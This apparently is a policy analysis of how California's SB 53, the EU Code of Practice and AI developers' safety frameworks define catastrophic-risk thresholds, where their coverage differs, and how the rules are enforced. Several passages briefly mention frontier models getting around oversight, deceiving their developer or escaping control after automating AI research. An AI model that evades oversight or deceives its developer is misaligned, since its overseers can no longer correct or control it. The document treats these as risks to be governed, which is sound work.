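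In cybersecurity, a yearly average can be more misleading. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, which would be about $500 billion without AI. About 73% of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. But 679,000 frauds of $100,000 each could account for the entire increase without any incident coming close to SB 53's $1 billion figure. The paper acknowledges this and uses that figure only as a rough reference point.

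The total also depends on weak assumptions. The $500 billion baseline could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and the increase changes in proportion. The calculation leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

More structured models make such assumptions easier to see and criticise. The research organisation SaferAI describes a general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). An analyst defines the scenarios, models each one, estimates the risk without AI, chooses tests that indicate the relevant capability, estimates how a given score would change the risk, and combines the results.

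SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which changing one updates the others, and compares human estimates with those of language models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the paper's nine scenarios. Such a network shows which assumption contributes most to the uncertainty, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

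### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that estimates this uncertain can still be useful. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. Aviation and nuclear power already use risk thresholds. The US aviation industry, for example, allows at most one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight hours.

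Under this proposal, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards, and that capability becomes the threshold. Testers then check each AI model's capabilities instead of estimating the risk again for every release. The EU Code requires providers to estimate both probability and severity, which gives them some of the information they need for this approach, but it sets no risk limit of its own.

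Koessler and colleagues argue mainly that society cares about harm, and that a capability is only a rough indicator of it. They think companies pay too much attention to whether a capability could cause a disaster and too little to how likely that is, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary. Measuring risks in a common unit would also show whether a company was tolerating ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after an inconvenient result, that the risk is acceptable.

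Koessler and colleagues also accept that AI risk estimates are unreliable and that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. In the imaginary example, a company could cut its estimated risk by 90% by assuming 0.2 attempts a year instead of 2, and no test of the model would disprove that assumption. The researchers therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

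### Specifying an attacker instead

The opposing view is that nobody can estimate the probability of a deliberate attack well enough for this purpose. Engineers can learn how often an aircraft part fails from millions of flight hours, but attackers are few, hide their plans, and may change their target or method in response to a new defence.

Righetti describes a long dispute among specialists over whether quantitative risk assessment suits terrorism. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. In a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. One five-year period could hardly show whether 50% or 20% had been the better estimate, and estimates for an event expected once in a thousand years are much harder to check.

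A regulator can avoid this problem by describing the attacker that a defence must withstand and leaving out the probability of an attack. The term for this in nuclear security rules is a "design basis threat". The EU Code uses the same method for the theft of model weights, describing the attacker as ten professionals with a budget of €1 million.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* supports expected-harm estimates, but says its proposed minimum standard for cyberattacks would stand even if its dollar estimates changed. Under that standard, a model would need stronger safeguards once tests reliably showed that it could, at least sometimes, complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Two models released in April 2026 did: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10,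 up from 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation.

### Both approaches applied to the example

A regulator might allow a model to add at most 0.5 percentage points a year to the risk of an attack with more than 50 casualties. With two attempts a year, the model could then raise the chance of success by at most 0.625 points, because 2 × 0.00625 × 0.40 = 0.5%. The example's rise of 2 points is more than three times this limit. With 0.2 attempts a year, the limit is 6.25 points, so the same model would be acceptable. It would also be acceptable with two attempts a year if the regulator set the harm threshold at 1,000 casualties instead of 50, because the limit would then be 5 points.

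Another regulator might specify a science graduate working alone for six months, and require safeguards once a model raises that person's chance of success by 1 percentage point. The model in the example needs safeguards under this rule however many people try, which makes the rule easier to apply and harder to manipulate. But choosing 1 point still means accepting some level of risk, and the regulator doesn't know how much because it depends on the number of attempts. A model just below the threshold would add a risk of about 0.8% a year if there were two attempts a year, and 0.08% if there were 0.2 attempts a year.

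The two approaches work better together. If the true number of attempts is between 0.2 and 2 a year, a rise in their success rate of less than 0.625 percentage points is acceptable anywhere in that range, and a rise of more than 6.25 points is always unacceptable. The regulator needs a better estimate of attempts only for models whose effect falls between those figures. It could set the capability threshold at 0.625 points as a precaution, and explain the assumptions about attackers that would justify a higher one.

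With the example's baseline, the laboratory trial's central estimate of a 1.4-fold increase adds 0.2 points, which is acceptable at either number of attempts. The top of the trial's interval adds about 0.8 points, which is too high if there are two attempts a year. If a larger trial ruled out anything above a 2.25-fold increase, and the ratio held for a whole attack, it would show that the increase from those models is acceptable at either number of attempts, so nobody would need to know how often attackers try.

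## Which risks does one definition cover and the other miss?

Nobody can reliably estimate how many casualties would result from helping an attacker, so a risk can fall within SB 53 and outside a developer's thresholds, or the other way round. The EU Code covers most of the cases below because it has no casualty figure and isn't limited to one kind of attacker.

A law can cover a risk without requiring companies to control it. The EU Code lets a provider go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. But ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for developers' commitments and doesn't itself require a company to reduce a risk it has found.

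| Case | Does SB 53 cover it? | Does the EU Code? | Do developers' thresholds? | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that harms 200 people | Yes | Yes, with no fixed figure | Often, though it is below OpenAI's figure for severe harm | The text of OpenAI's framework |
| Help for a state or expert team | Yes, if the help is material | Yes | Mostly for novel weapons only | The text of the thresholds |
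| Cyberattack directed by a human | No | Yes, if large-scale | OpenAI's do | The text of SB 53 |
| Many small harms | Probably not | It can | Partly | One reading of "single incident" |
| Large-scale manipulation | No, apart from theft | Yes | Google DeepMind's do, OpenAI's don't | The text of SB 53 |
| Automated AI research | Not by itself | As a source of other risks | OpenAI's and Anthropic's do | The text of SB 53, though one reading narrows the gap |

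### An attack that harms 200 people

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures another 180 would exceed its threshold of 50. It would also have exceeded the threshold of 100 in the earlier draft that the California Assembly analysed. CSIS describes the American thresholds as numbers of deaths, a description that would exclude this attack.

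An attack that would harm 200 people is too small for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people. But the gap between the law and OpenAI's framework is narrower in practice than you would expect from their casualty figures, because OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry has no such figure. A model that lets a novice make a known nerve agent reaches that threshold whether the likely attack would harm 200 people or 20,000. OpenAI uses its casualty figure earlier, when it decides which capabilities to track.

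The choice of definition could make a difference for radiological weapons, which METR expects to kill relatively few people. SB 53 and the EU Code both name these weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for them, and Anthropic covers them only in its separate compliance framework.

OpenAI's high threshold makes sense as a way to set a company's priorities, since a safety team that gave every risk of 50 casualties as much attention as a pandemic would have less time for the pandemic. But SB 53 still applies to the smaller attack.

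### Help for a state or an expert team

The weapons part of SB 53's definition covers help given to anyone. The only government it exempts is the US federal government, so help to an allied country's weapons laboratory is not exempt.

Developers' thresholds cover only some of the help a model could give skilled attackers. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons both describe skilled people, but only when the weapon is new. If a model let a trained team produce a known pathogen in three months instead of a year, that help would meet neither of OpenAI's levels as worded, and Microsoft would rate it Medium. Meta comes closest to covering this case, since one of its outcomes is a skilled, well-resourced group producing a known type of biological weapon on a larger scale.

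It is less clear that SB 53 covers the trained team. The model must materially contribute to the harm, and its contribution may not count as material if the team would have succeeded without it nine months later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 11 September hearing, concentrates on untrained people when it discusses biological weapons. It cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. A developer could use that passage to argue that legislators weren't thinking of experts, but the argument is weak because OpenAI had already published a threshold that specified novices, and legislators chose wording that didn't.

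The EU Code avoids the problem because it also requires providers to consider impact, including whether a model helps the team cause a much larger outbreak, however skilled the team already was.

Developers could argue that governments are better placed to deal with expert attackers, since a filter on a public chatbot won't stop a state weapons programme. The argument is weaker for a small group of trained people without state backing, who might get past their last obstacle with a model's help.

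### A cyberattack directed by a human

SB 53's cyberattack provision applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If two criminals directed a model step by step through an attack that destroyed $1.5 billion of equipment and data, the damage would exceed the law's minimum, but the provision would not cover the attack.

This gap follows from the text, because the phrase about oversight comes before the words "either a cyberattack or" and so applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. Commentators read it the same way. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarises the branch as covering autonomous cyberattacks, ARI refers to autonomous criminal activity, and the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* refers to autonomous crime. None of these is a court ruling or a law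 firm's opinion, but the bill's history supports their reading, because the July draft covered assisting a cyberattack and the enacted law doesn't.

The EU Code has no such condition. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Its examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, which a human attacker could use. The chapter lists a model's degree of autonomy only as one possible source of risk. OpenAI's High threshold also applies if a model automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, whether or not a human then directs the attack.

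California's rule may be narrower partly because of advice from the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that models can commit crimes in new ways because they can work with little or no human prompting. There are also practical reasons to leave out attacks that humans direct. Prosecutors can charge a human hacker, and companies need much of the same help from models to test their own defences.

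But the committee also wrote that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, and that a model can now write the malicious code. This is true whether or not a human is watching. The advice on marginal risk therefore explains why the definition includes cyberattacks better than it explains why the model has to act alone. ARI noted in 2025 that several companies had already found people using their models for cyberattacks.

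The gap will probably shrink as models improve, because a model that can carry out most of an attack for a human may also be able to finish one by itself. SB 53 concerns what a model might do, so the developer would then have to consider an autonomous attack. A model that could only write parts of an attack would still fall outside the branch on autonomous attacks.

### Many small harms

Suppose a model runs an email scam without supervision and takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 people. The $1.2 billion total exceeds SB 53's damage figure, and the statute's list of crimes includes theft by false pretence. Whether the scam counts depends on whether the thefts are a "single incident", a term the statute doesn't define.

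If one command sent all the emails in one afternoon, the Attorney General could plausibly call it one incident. If the model found its victims over six months and told each a different story, the developer would have the better argument that these were separate incidents, partly because legislators deleted broader wording from the law. This gap therefore depends on an interpretation of the law, though a fairly strong one.

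The EU Code doesn't require a single incident. It treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if the risk grows with the number of people a model reaches. It also lists economic security among the subjects a provider must consider when looking for risks. The scam might fall under harmful manipulation, which includes deceiving large populations through personalised targeting. A provider would have to decide whether the harm was significant enough.

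OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident either, but its damage figure is much larger, at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even the $67.9 billion a year that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated for added cybercrime falls short of that. OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity has no damage figure and covers more of these harms because it concerns the volume of attacks. However, it applies to automated hacking, so it misses persuasive scam emails that involve no hacking.

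A good argument for keeping the single-incident rule is that almost any popular technology would count as causing a catastrophe if the law added up small losses over a year. Criminals already use email to steal far more than $1 billion a year, and laws on fraud and consumer protection deal with the individual cases. The argument is weaker when the harms share one technical cause. If a model carried out 30 separate attacks without supervision and seriously injured five people in each, 150 people would be hurt, and the developer could have looked for the underlying fault before release.

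### Large-scale manipulation

CSET notes that every provider that follows the EU Code must assess harmful manipulation. SB 53 has no equivalent. Deception by a model appears in the act only as theft by false pretence and as a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. A model that changed millions of votes through false personal messages would meet neither description and wouldn't necessarily kill anyone or damage any property.

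Legislators knew about the risk of manipulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection begins its account of the dangers of frontier models with propaganda and misinformation. It reports that people had already used deepfakes to try to influence elections, and that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, especially when they have personal information about the listener. It also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly placed chatbots on Reddit to try to change users' minds. When the committee explains the definition of catastrophic risk, it doesn't say why manipulation is missing.

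The omission extends beyond California. According to CSIS, none of the American bills it compared covers risks other than weapons, serious crimes, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the EU also covers risks to society such as manipulation and violations of rights. Among developers, Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm.

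A definition based on deaths and property damage can't easily include a distorted election, because there is no obvious way to measure the harm in those terms. An American law that made companies assess lawful political persuasion would also probably be challenged in court on constitutional free speech grounds. These are good reasons to leave manipulation out of this definition, but the risk may be no smaller than the ones California included. A developer that had to comply only with SB 53 would not need to examine manipulation.

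The EU's broader coverage may achieve little at first, because a company can comply by using a fairly weak measure of manipulation until researchers agree on a better one.

### Automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for models that automate AI research, but SB 53 doesn't treat faster research as a harm. Doubling the pace of AI progress would not itself injure anyone, even if it led to more dangerous models sooner.

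One possible but untested reading of SB 53 narrows this gap. The developer's use of "a frontier model" must materially contribute to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model", but the text doesn't expressly require the two to be the same model. If a company uses one model to design its successor, and the successor escapes control and causes a disaster, the company's use of the earlier model could count as a material contribution. The risk would still have to be foreseeable, which becomes harder to show with each generation of models between the design work and the disaster.

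The EU Code addresses the connection more directly. The European Commission lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and it recognises that a model creating or improving other models by itself may lead to loss of control. Before a release, a provider must also tell the European AI Office how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The Office can therefore learn about an acceleration in AI research without having to treat it as a harm.

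It makes sense for a statute based on harm to leave out research speed. Faster research can also produce better medicines or safeguards, and legislators would have to define a normal rate of progress, which even Anthropic has found difficult. But a company assessing its risks under SB 53 can then concentrate on the model it has, while the more serious danger may come from the one it is about to build.

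### What counts as already available?

The texts also differ in what they treat as already available to an attacker, which can determine whether a new model counts as adding any risk.

SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't count foundation models as sources, so a developer can't rely on a rival's chatbot, even if anyone can use it for free. The definition of "foundation model" sets no minimum for computing power, so small models can't serve as sources either, including those that anyone can download. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes the exclusion more loosely, as covering information that is accessible without a frontier model. Under that description, but not under the statute, a developer could point to a rival's model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

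A developer might still try to rely on a rival's model indirectly. If someone posted a chatbot's answer on a public website, the developer could argue that the website was the source. It could also argue that its own model didn't materially contribute to an attack because the attacker could have got the same help from a competitor. The text doesn't rule out either argument, but a court would have reason to doubt the second, because accepting it would restore a comparison that legislators left out of the exclusion.

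Developers' own policies vary more.

| Text | What counts as already available | Can a rival's new model reduce the assessed risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Not under the exclusion, but possibly through causation |
| OpenAI, biology High | The tools of 2021 | Not for the threshold, but possibly for the safeguards |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | Not for the threshold |
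| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift | Tools other than generative AI | No |
| Amazon | Public sources | The wording doesn't settle it |
| Meta | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI | Yes |

Suppose 4% of novices complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 9% with the best model on the market, and 10% with a new model. The new model adds 6 percentage points by OpenAI's measure, which compares it with the 2021 tools, but only 1 point by Meta's, which compares it with the best model on the market. If six companies in turn each release a model that is 1 point better than the last, the success rate rises from 4% to 10%, but Meta's method never shows an increase of more than 1 point.

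Competitors can still affect OpenAI's decisions despite its fixed baseline. Under a clause in its Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's recommended safeguards also depend partly on what competitors do. Both companies can therefore find that a model has crossed a threshold and still respond less strictly because of a rival.

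The EU Code has no single baseline. A provider may study the capabilities of other models on the market when it gathers information about a risk, but the AI Office accepts marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The Code also lets a provider do less work, such as skipping outside evaluation, if its model is similarly safe to or safer than a "safe reference model". The European Commission requires that the reference model was on the market before the Code's publication or has passed a full risk assessment, and that there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know enough about how the reference model works, which usually limits the choice to its own models.

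For theft, however, the Code exempts models from its security requirements if they are weaker than a downloadable model, whether or not the downloadable model is safe.

The argument for discounting rivals' models is strongest when thousands of people have already copied a rival's weights. Nobody can recall those copies, so guarding a weaker model protects few people and costs its developer money. The argument is much less convincing for a rival's chatbot, because the rival can add safeguards next week or withdraw the model. Until then, a second unprotected chatbot gives an attacker another chance to get an answer that the first one refused.

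## How do developers use their own thresholds to comply with the laws?

Under SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Developers therefore set their own tests for a risk that the law defines by size of harm, with figures of 50 people and $1 billion. They may use several tiers of thresholds, as many already did.

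### What the framework commits a developer to

The framework must cover ten subjects, several of which depend on the thresholds. A company must describe how it applies mitigations in response to its threshold assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If a threshold is too high for a dangerous model to reach, the framework may never require safeguards for that model.

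A large developer must also implement its framework and comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) therefore describes the framework's commitments as legally binding. If a company committed in its framework to running a laboratory trial before releasing any model near its biological threshold, skipping the trial would break the law, even though SB 53 itself requires no such trial. A company that had promised only to consider whether a trial was appropriate could skip it with less legal risk, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

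A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An analysis by the California Legislature describes this as reporting "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained". The statute doesn't use those words, but a developer would find it hard to summarise the result of a threshold assessment honestly without saying whether the threshold was reached.

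The report can form part of a system card, the document developers usually publish about a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is one example. It reports that the underlying model has reached CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about this judgement. The card also includes routine details that SB 53 requires, such as the type of output the model produces and how to contact the company.

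A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models it uses internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the Office. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification. Because the deadline falls after the change, a company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. Readers of the transparency report might notice the change sooner, but only if the report's summary was detailed enough.

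A developer may also redact parts of the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could therefore publish the general wording of a biological threshold and withhold the list of laboratory skills it tests for.

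### Can a threshold be too high?

Suppose a company's only threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a model's ability to help make a weapon that could kill 10,000 people. Its new model can help make a nerve agent that could kill 300 people in one attack. The possible harm exceeds SB 53's figure, but the model hasn't reached the company's threshold. Whether the company has complied depends on how much the threshold clause requires.

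On the narrower reading, the clause requires the developer only to describe its thresholds. All ten subjects follow the words "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", and the clause concerns thresholds "used by" the developer, whether or not the state would consider them suitable. One of the ten subjects is the use of outside assessors, and the same wording can hardly make outside assessment compulsory, because SB 53 dropped the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

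Two summaries of the law fit this reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the threshold duty as a duty to be more transparent, and the Future of Privacy Forum summarises the framework as a description of how a company identifies, mitigates and governs catastrophic risks. According to the act's findings, too, its aim is transparency, and safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". On this view, the company complies by publishing its 10,000-death threshold, and anyone who thinks it is too high can object.

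On the broader reading, the threshold must be able to detect the risk that the law defines. "Catastrophic risk" is a defined term, and under the clause the thresholds are meant to identify whether a model could pose one. A threshold of 10,000 deaths can't identify the risk from the nerve agent. The act also defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and its findings call for standardised and objective reporting.

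Kodama and Chen lean towards this reading when they write that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the risks on its list. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. But these are general summaries, like the two that support the other reading, and none of the four discusses thresholds that are set too high, so they are much weaker evidence than the text of the law.

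The text best supports a position between the two. A framework needs some way to detect catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, because otherwise the reference to that term would have no effect. The company can still choose which capability to measure, how to test for it and how large a safety margin to leave. It could then use the 10,000-death threshold as an upper tier, above one that catches smaller attacks, but not as the only tier. The requirement that courts construe the act liberally also favours this reading.

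The Attorney General would find it harder to prove that a threshold was too high if it had no casualty figure, as with OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry. The Attorney General would have to show that a model below the threshold could still pose a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, and the evidence would depend on uncertain estimates of how often people would attack.

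The rule against materially false or misleading statements may be easier to apply. It covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. If the imaginary company claimed that its framework dealt with catastrophic risk as California defines it, the claim could be misleading. The company would have a defence if the claim was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. It could avoid the problem by stating publicly that its threshold leaves out smaller attacks, but that statement would be evidence of the gap.

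New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California's, according to Kodama and Chen. A company that has published only a brief description of its thresholds may have to add detail.

### Anthropic's separate legal document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers both SB 53 and the EU Code. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

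The first version of that policy shows why a company might want two documents. In 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An AI model also had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be one that "wouldn't have occurred without it". SB 53's figures are much lower, and the law requires only a material contribution. If Anthropic had submitted that policy as its legal framework, its test would have been harder to meet than the statute's on both the size of the harm and the model's role in causing it.

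Keeping the policy separate from its SB 53 framework also affects what Anthropic has to explain. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, with sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports and their external review. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. If the policy were its SB 53 framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for each material change within 30 days. Because the policy is voluntary, the company lists its revisions by choice.

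When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it said SB 53 ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments as competition grows. That is true of commitments in the compliance framework, but the 30-day rule doesn't require a company to justify weakening a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

A court might not accept such a clear division. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, whatever its title, and Anthropic's voluntary policy also contains protocols for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The two documents overlap in practice too, since the September system card describes a single set of tests as following both. But the law requires a developer to write and publish "a" framework, which suggests that the company can choose which document counts. Treating every voluntary policy as binding would also discourage companies from promising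 more than the law requires. A court would therefore probably accept Anthropic's division, although the ban on misleading statements applies to the voluntary policy too.

The announcement says that the compliance framework uses tiers, but it doesn't mention the 50 people or $1 billion in SB 53's definition of harm, so it doesn't explain how Anthropic connects a tier to that harm.

### OpenAI's use of the statutory figure

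OpenAI also has two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI said in a May 2026 announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to connecting a developer's thresholds with California's harm figure. It gives a version of that figure as an example of severe harm, and its tiers describe capabilities that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI doesn't explain why its tier for helping novices is the right level for detecting a risk of 50 deaths rather than 5 or 5,000.

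OpenAI states that its framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, which makes it easier to challenge whether the two definitions match. Three parts of the framework might not fit California's definition.

The lowest weapons tier includes a model that gives minor uplift or "lowers barriers to experts". SB 53 isn't limited to help for novices, so a model that made a trained team much more likely to succeed with a known pathogen could pose a catastrophic risk under the law and still stay in that tier.

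The statute names nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI's upper weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. The company argues that nuclear weapons require scarce material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and that it can't fully study them outside classified settings. This explanation is reasonable for nuclear weapons but less so for radiological ones, which can spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

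The third is internal use. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages all catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its process to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. That process does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan an attack.

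### What other developers have published

Brookings estimates that five to eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, fall under the duties for large developers. The Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI documents in the table below are general safety frameworks from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so these companies may now rely on other documents to comply with it.

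| Document | Harm figure | Connection with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses | Through the phrase "severe harm", with no calculation |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not explicit |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Part of the threshold for novel weapons only |
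| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Severe scale", with no number | Part of the thresholds' wording |
| Meta (July 2025) | No casualty figure in its thresholds | Thresholds depend on scenarios ranked by impact |
| Microsoft (2025) | None in its thresholds | Levels depend on the user's skill and the weapon's novelty |
| xAI (August 2025) | Expected deaths and economic damage | Test scores with no link to a scenario |

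xAI's framework had both a harm figure and numerical thresholds, but nothing that joined them. It defined catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the thresholds themselves. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

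The limit on restricted questions measures whether a model refuses, not what it can do. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent could pass by declining to explain, and its score would not show how much it could help a user who got around the refusal. SB 53's clause concerns "capabilities", so a refusal rate alone would be a weak way to satisfy it.

### How the frameworks compare with the EU Code

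In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. For each of several topics, it listed the relevant measures next to a summary of what each company had written. It found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The Code requires measurable tiers and a justification for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were almost all qualitative, and the main gap was that neither company clearly showed which test result would mean that a model had crossed one. The exceptions were their highest thresholds for automated AI research. The institute also found that neither had explained how it set its thresholds. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons, and kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities that it shared only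 with selected organisations.

Google DeepMind matched its misuse thresholds with recommended security levels, but was still working out how to respond to models at the higher of its two levels for deceptive reasoning. Meta described what a model would have to do to reach each level, but didn't pair its thresholds with specific safeguards. It also withheld the details of its attack scenarios for security reasons. Kodama and Chen note that the European Commission suggests a gap analysis for companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, comparing their own measures with the Code's.

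*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored frameworks on how well they managed risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* received 16% for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept. It earned partial credit for defining severe harm, but lost marks because it didn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition or specify how many thousands of casualties would count as severe. The study's criteria called for a limit that combined probability with severity. SB 53 doesn't require one, so the low score doesn't show that OpenAI was breaking California law.

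Stelling, Yang and colleagues used a simpler method in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They collected quotations from companies' documents that were relevant to each of the Code's measures, and listed the measures for which they found fewer than three quotations. This count can show which parts of the Code had little precedent in the industry, but not whether a company with many relevant passages does what the Code asks.

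### Changes since those comparisons

The Future of Life Institute's comparison is out of date for two of the five companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, and it predates both companies' compliance documents.

OpenAI's newer document fills some of the gaps. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It also sets in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier, and allows a safety margin when deciding whether to accept a risk. It doesn't publish the scores or the size of the margin, so outsiders still can't check a decision against them. Under the Code, this document is only a public summary, and the full framework may contain more.

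Harmful manipulation remains the weakest area. The Code requires a measurable tier for it, but the public version of OpenAI's framework has none and calls the company's approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release would work better than testing it beforehand, because many of the risks come from influence campaigns.

Anthropic has a tier and a test for manipulation, but the test has limits. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals scored in the range associated with the second manipulation tier. The company called the result inconclusive because models now score so highly on the test that it may no longer distinguish between them, and because it measures their influence on simulated people instead of real ones.

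## What can regulators enforce, and what have they done so far?

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for its conduct, such as breaking its own framework or making a false statement about it, and for failing to report certain events. Cases about conduct depend mostly on the thresholds and promises the developer wrote for itself, while cases about unreported events depend partly on the harm figures in the statute. California's most prominent action so far, a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, relies at least mainly on older laws that use neither.

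### Penalties and the good-faith exception

A large developer can face a penalty under section 22757.15 if it fails to publish or submit a compliant document, makes a banned statement, doesn't report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

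The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer released a model without a safeguard that its framework required and left it online for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100.

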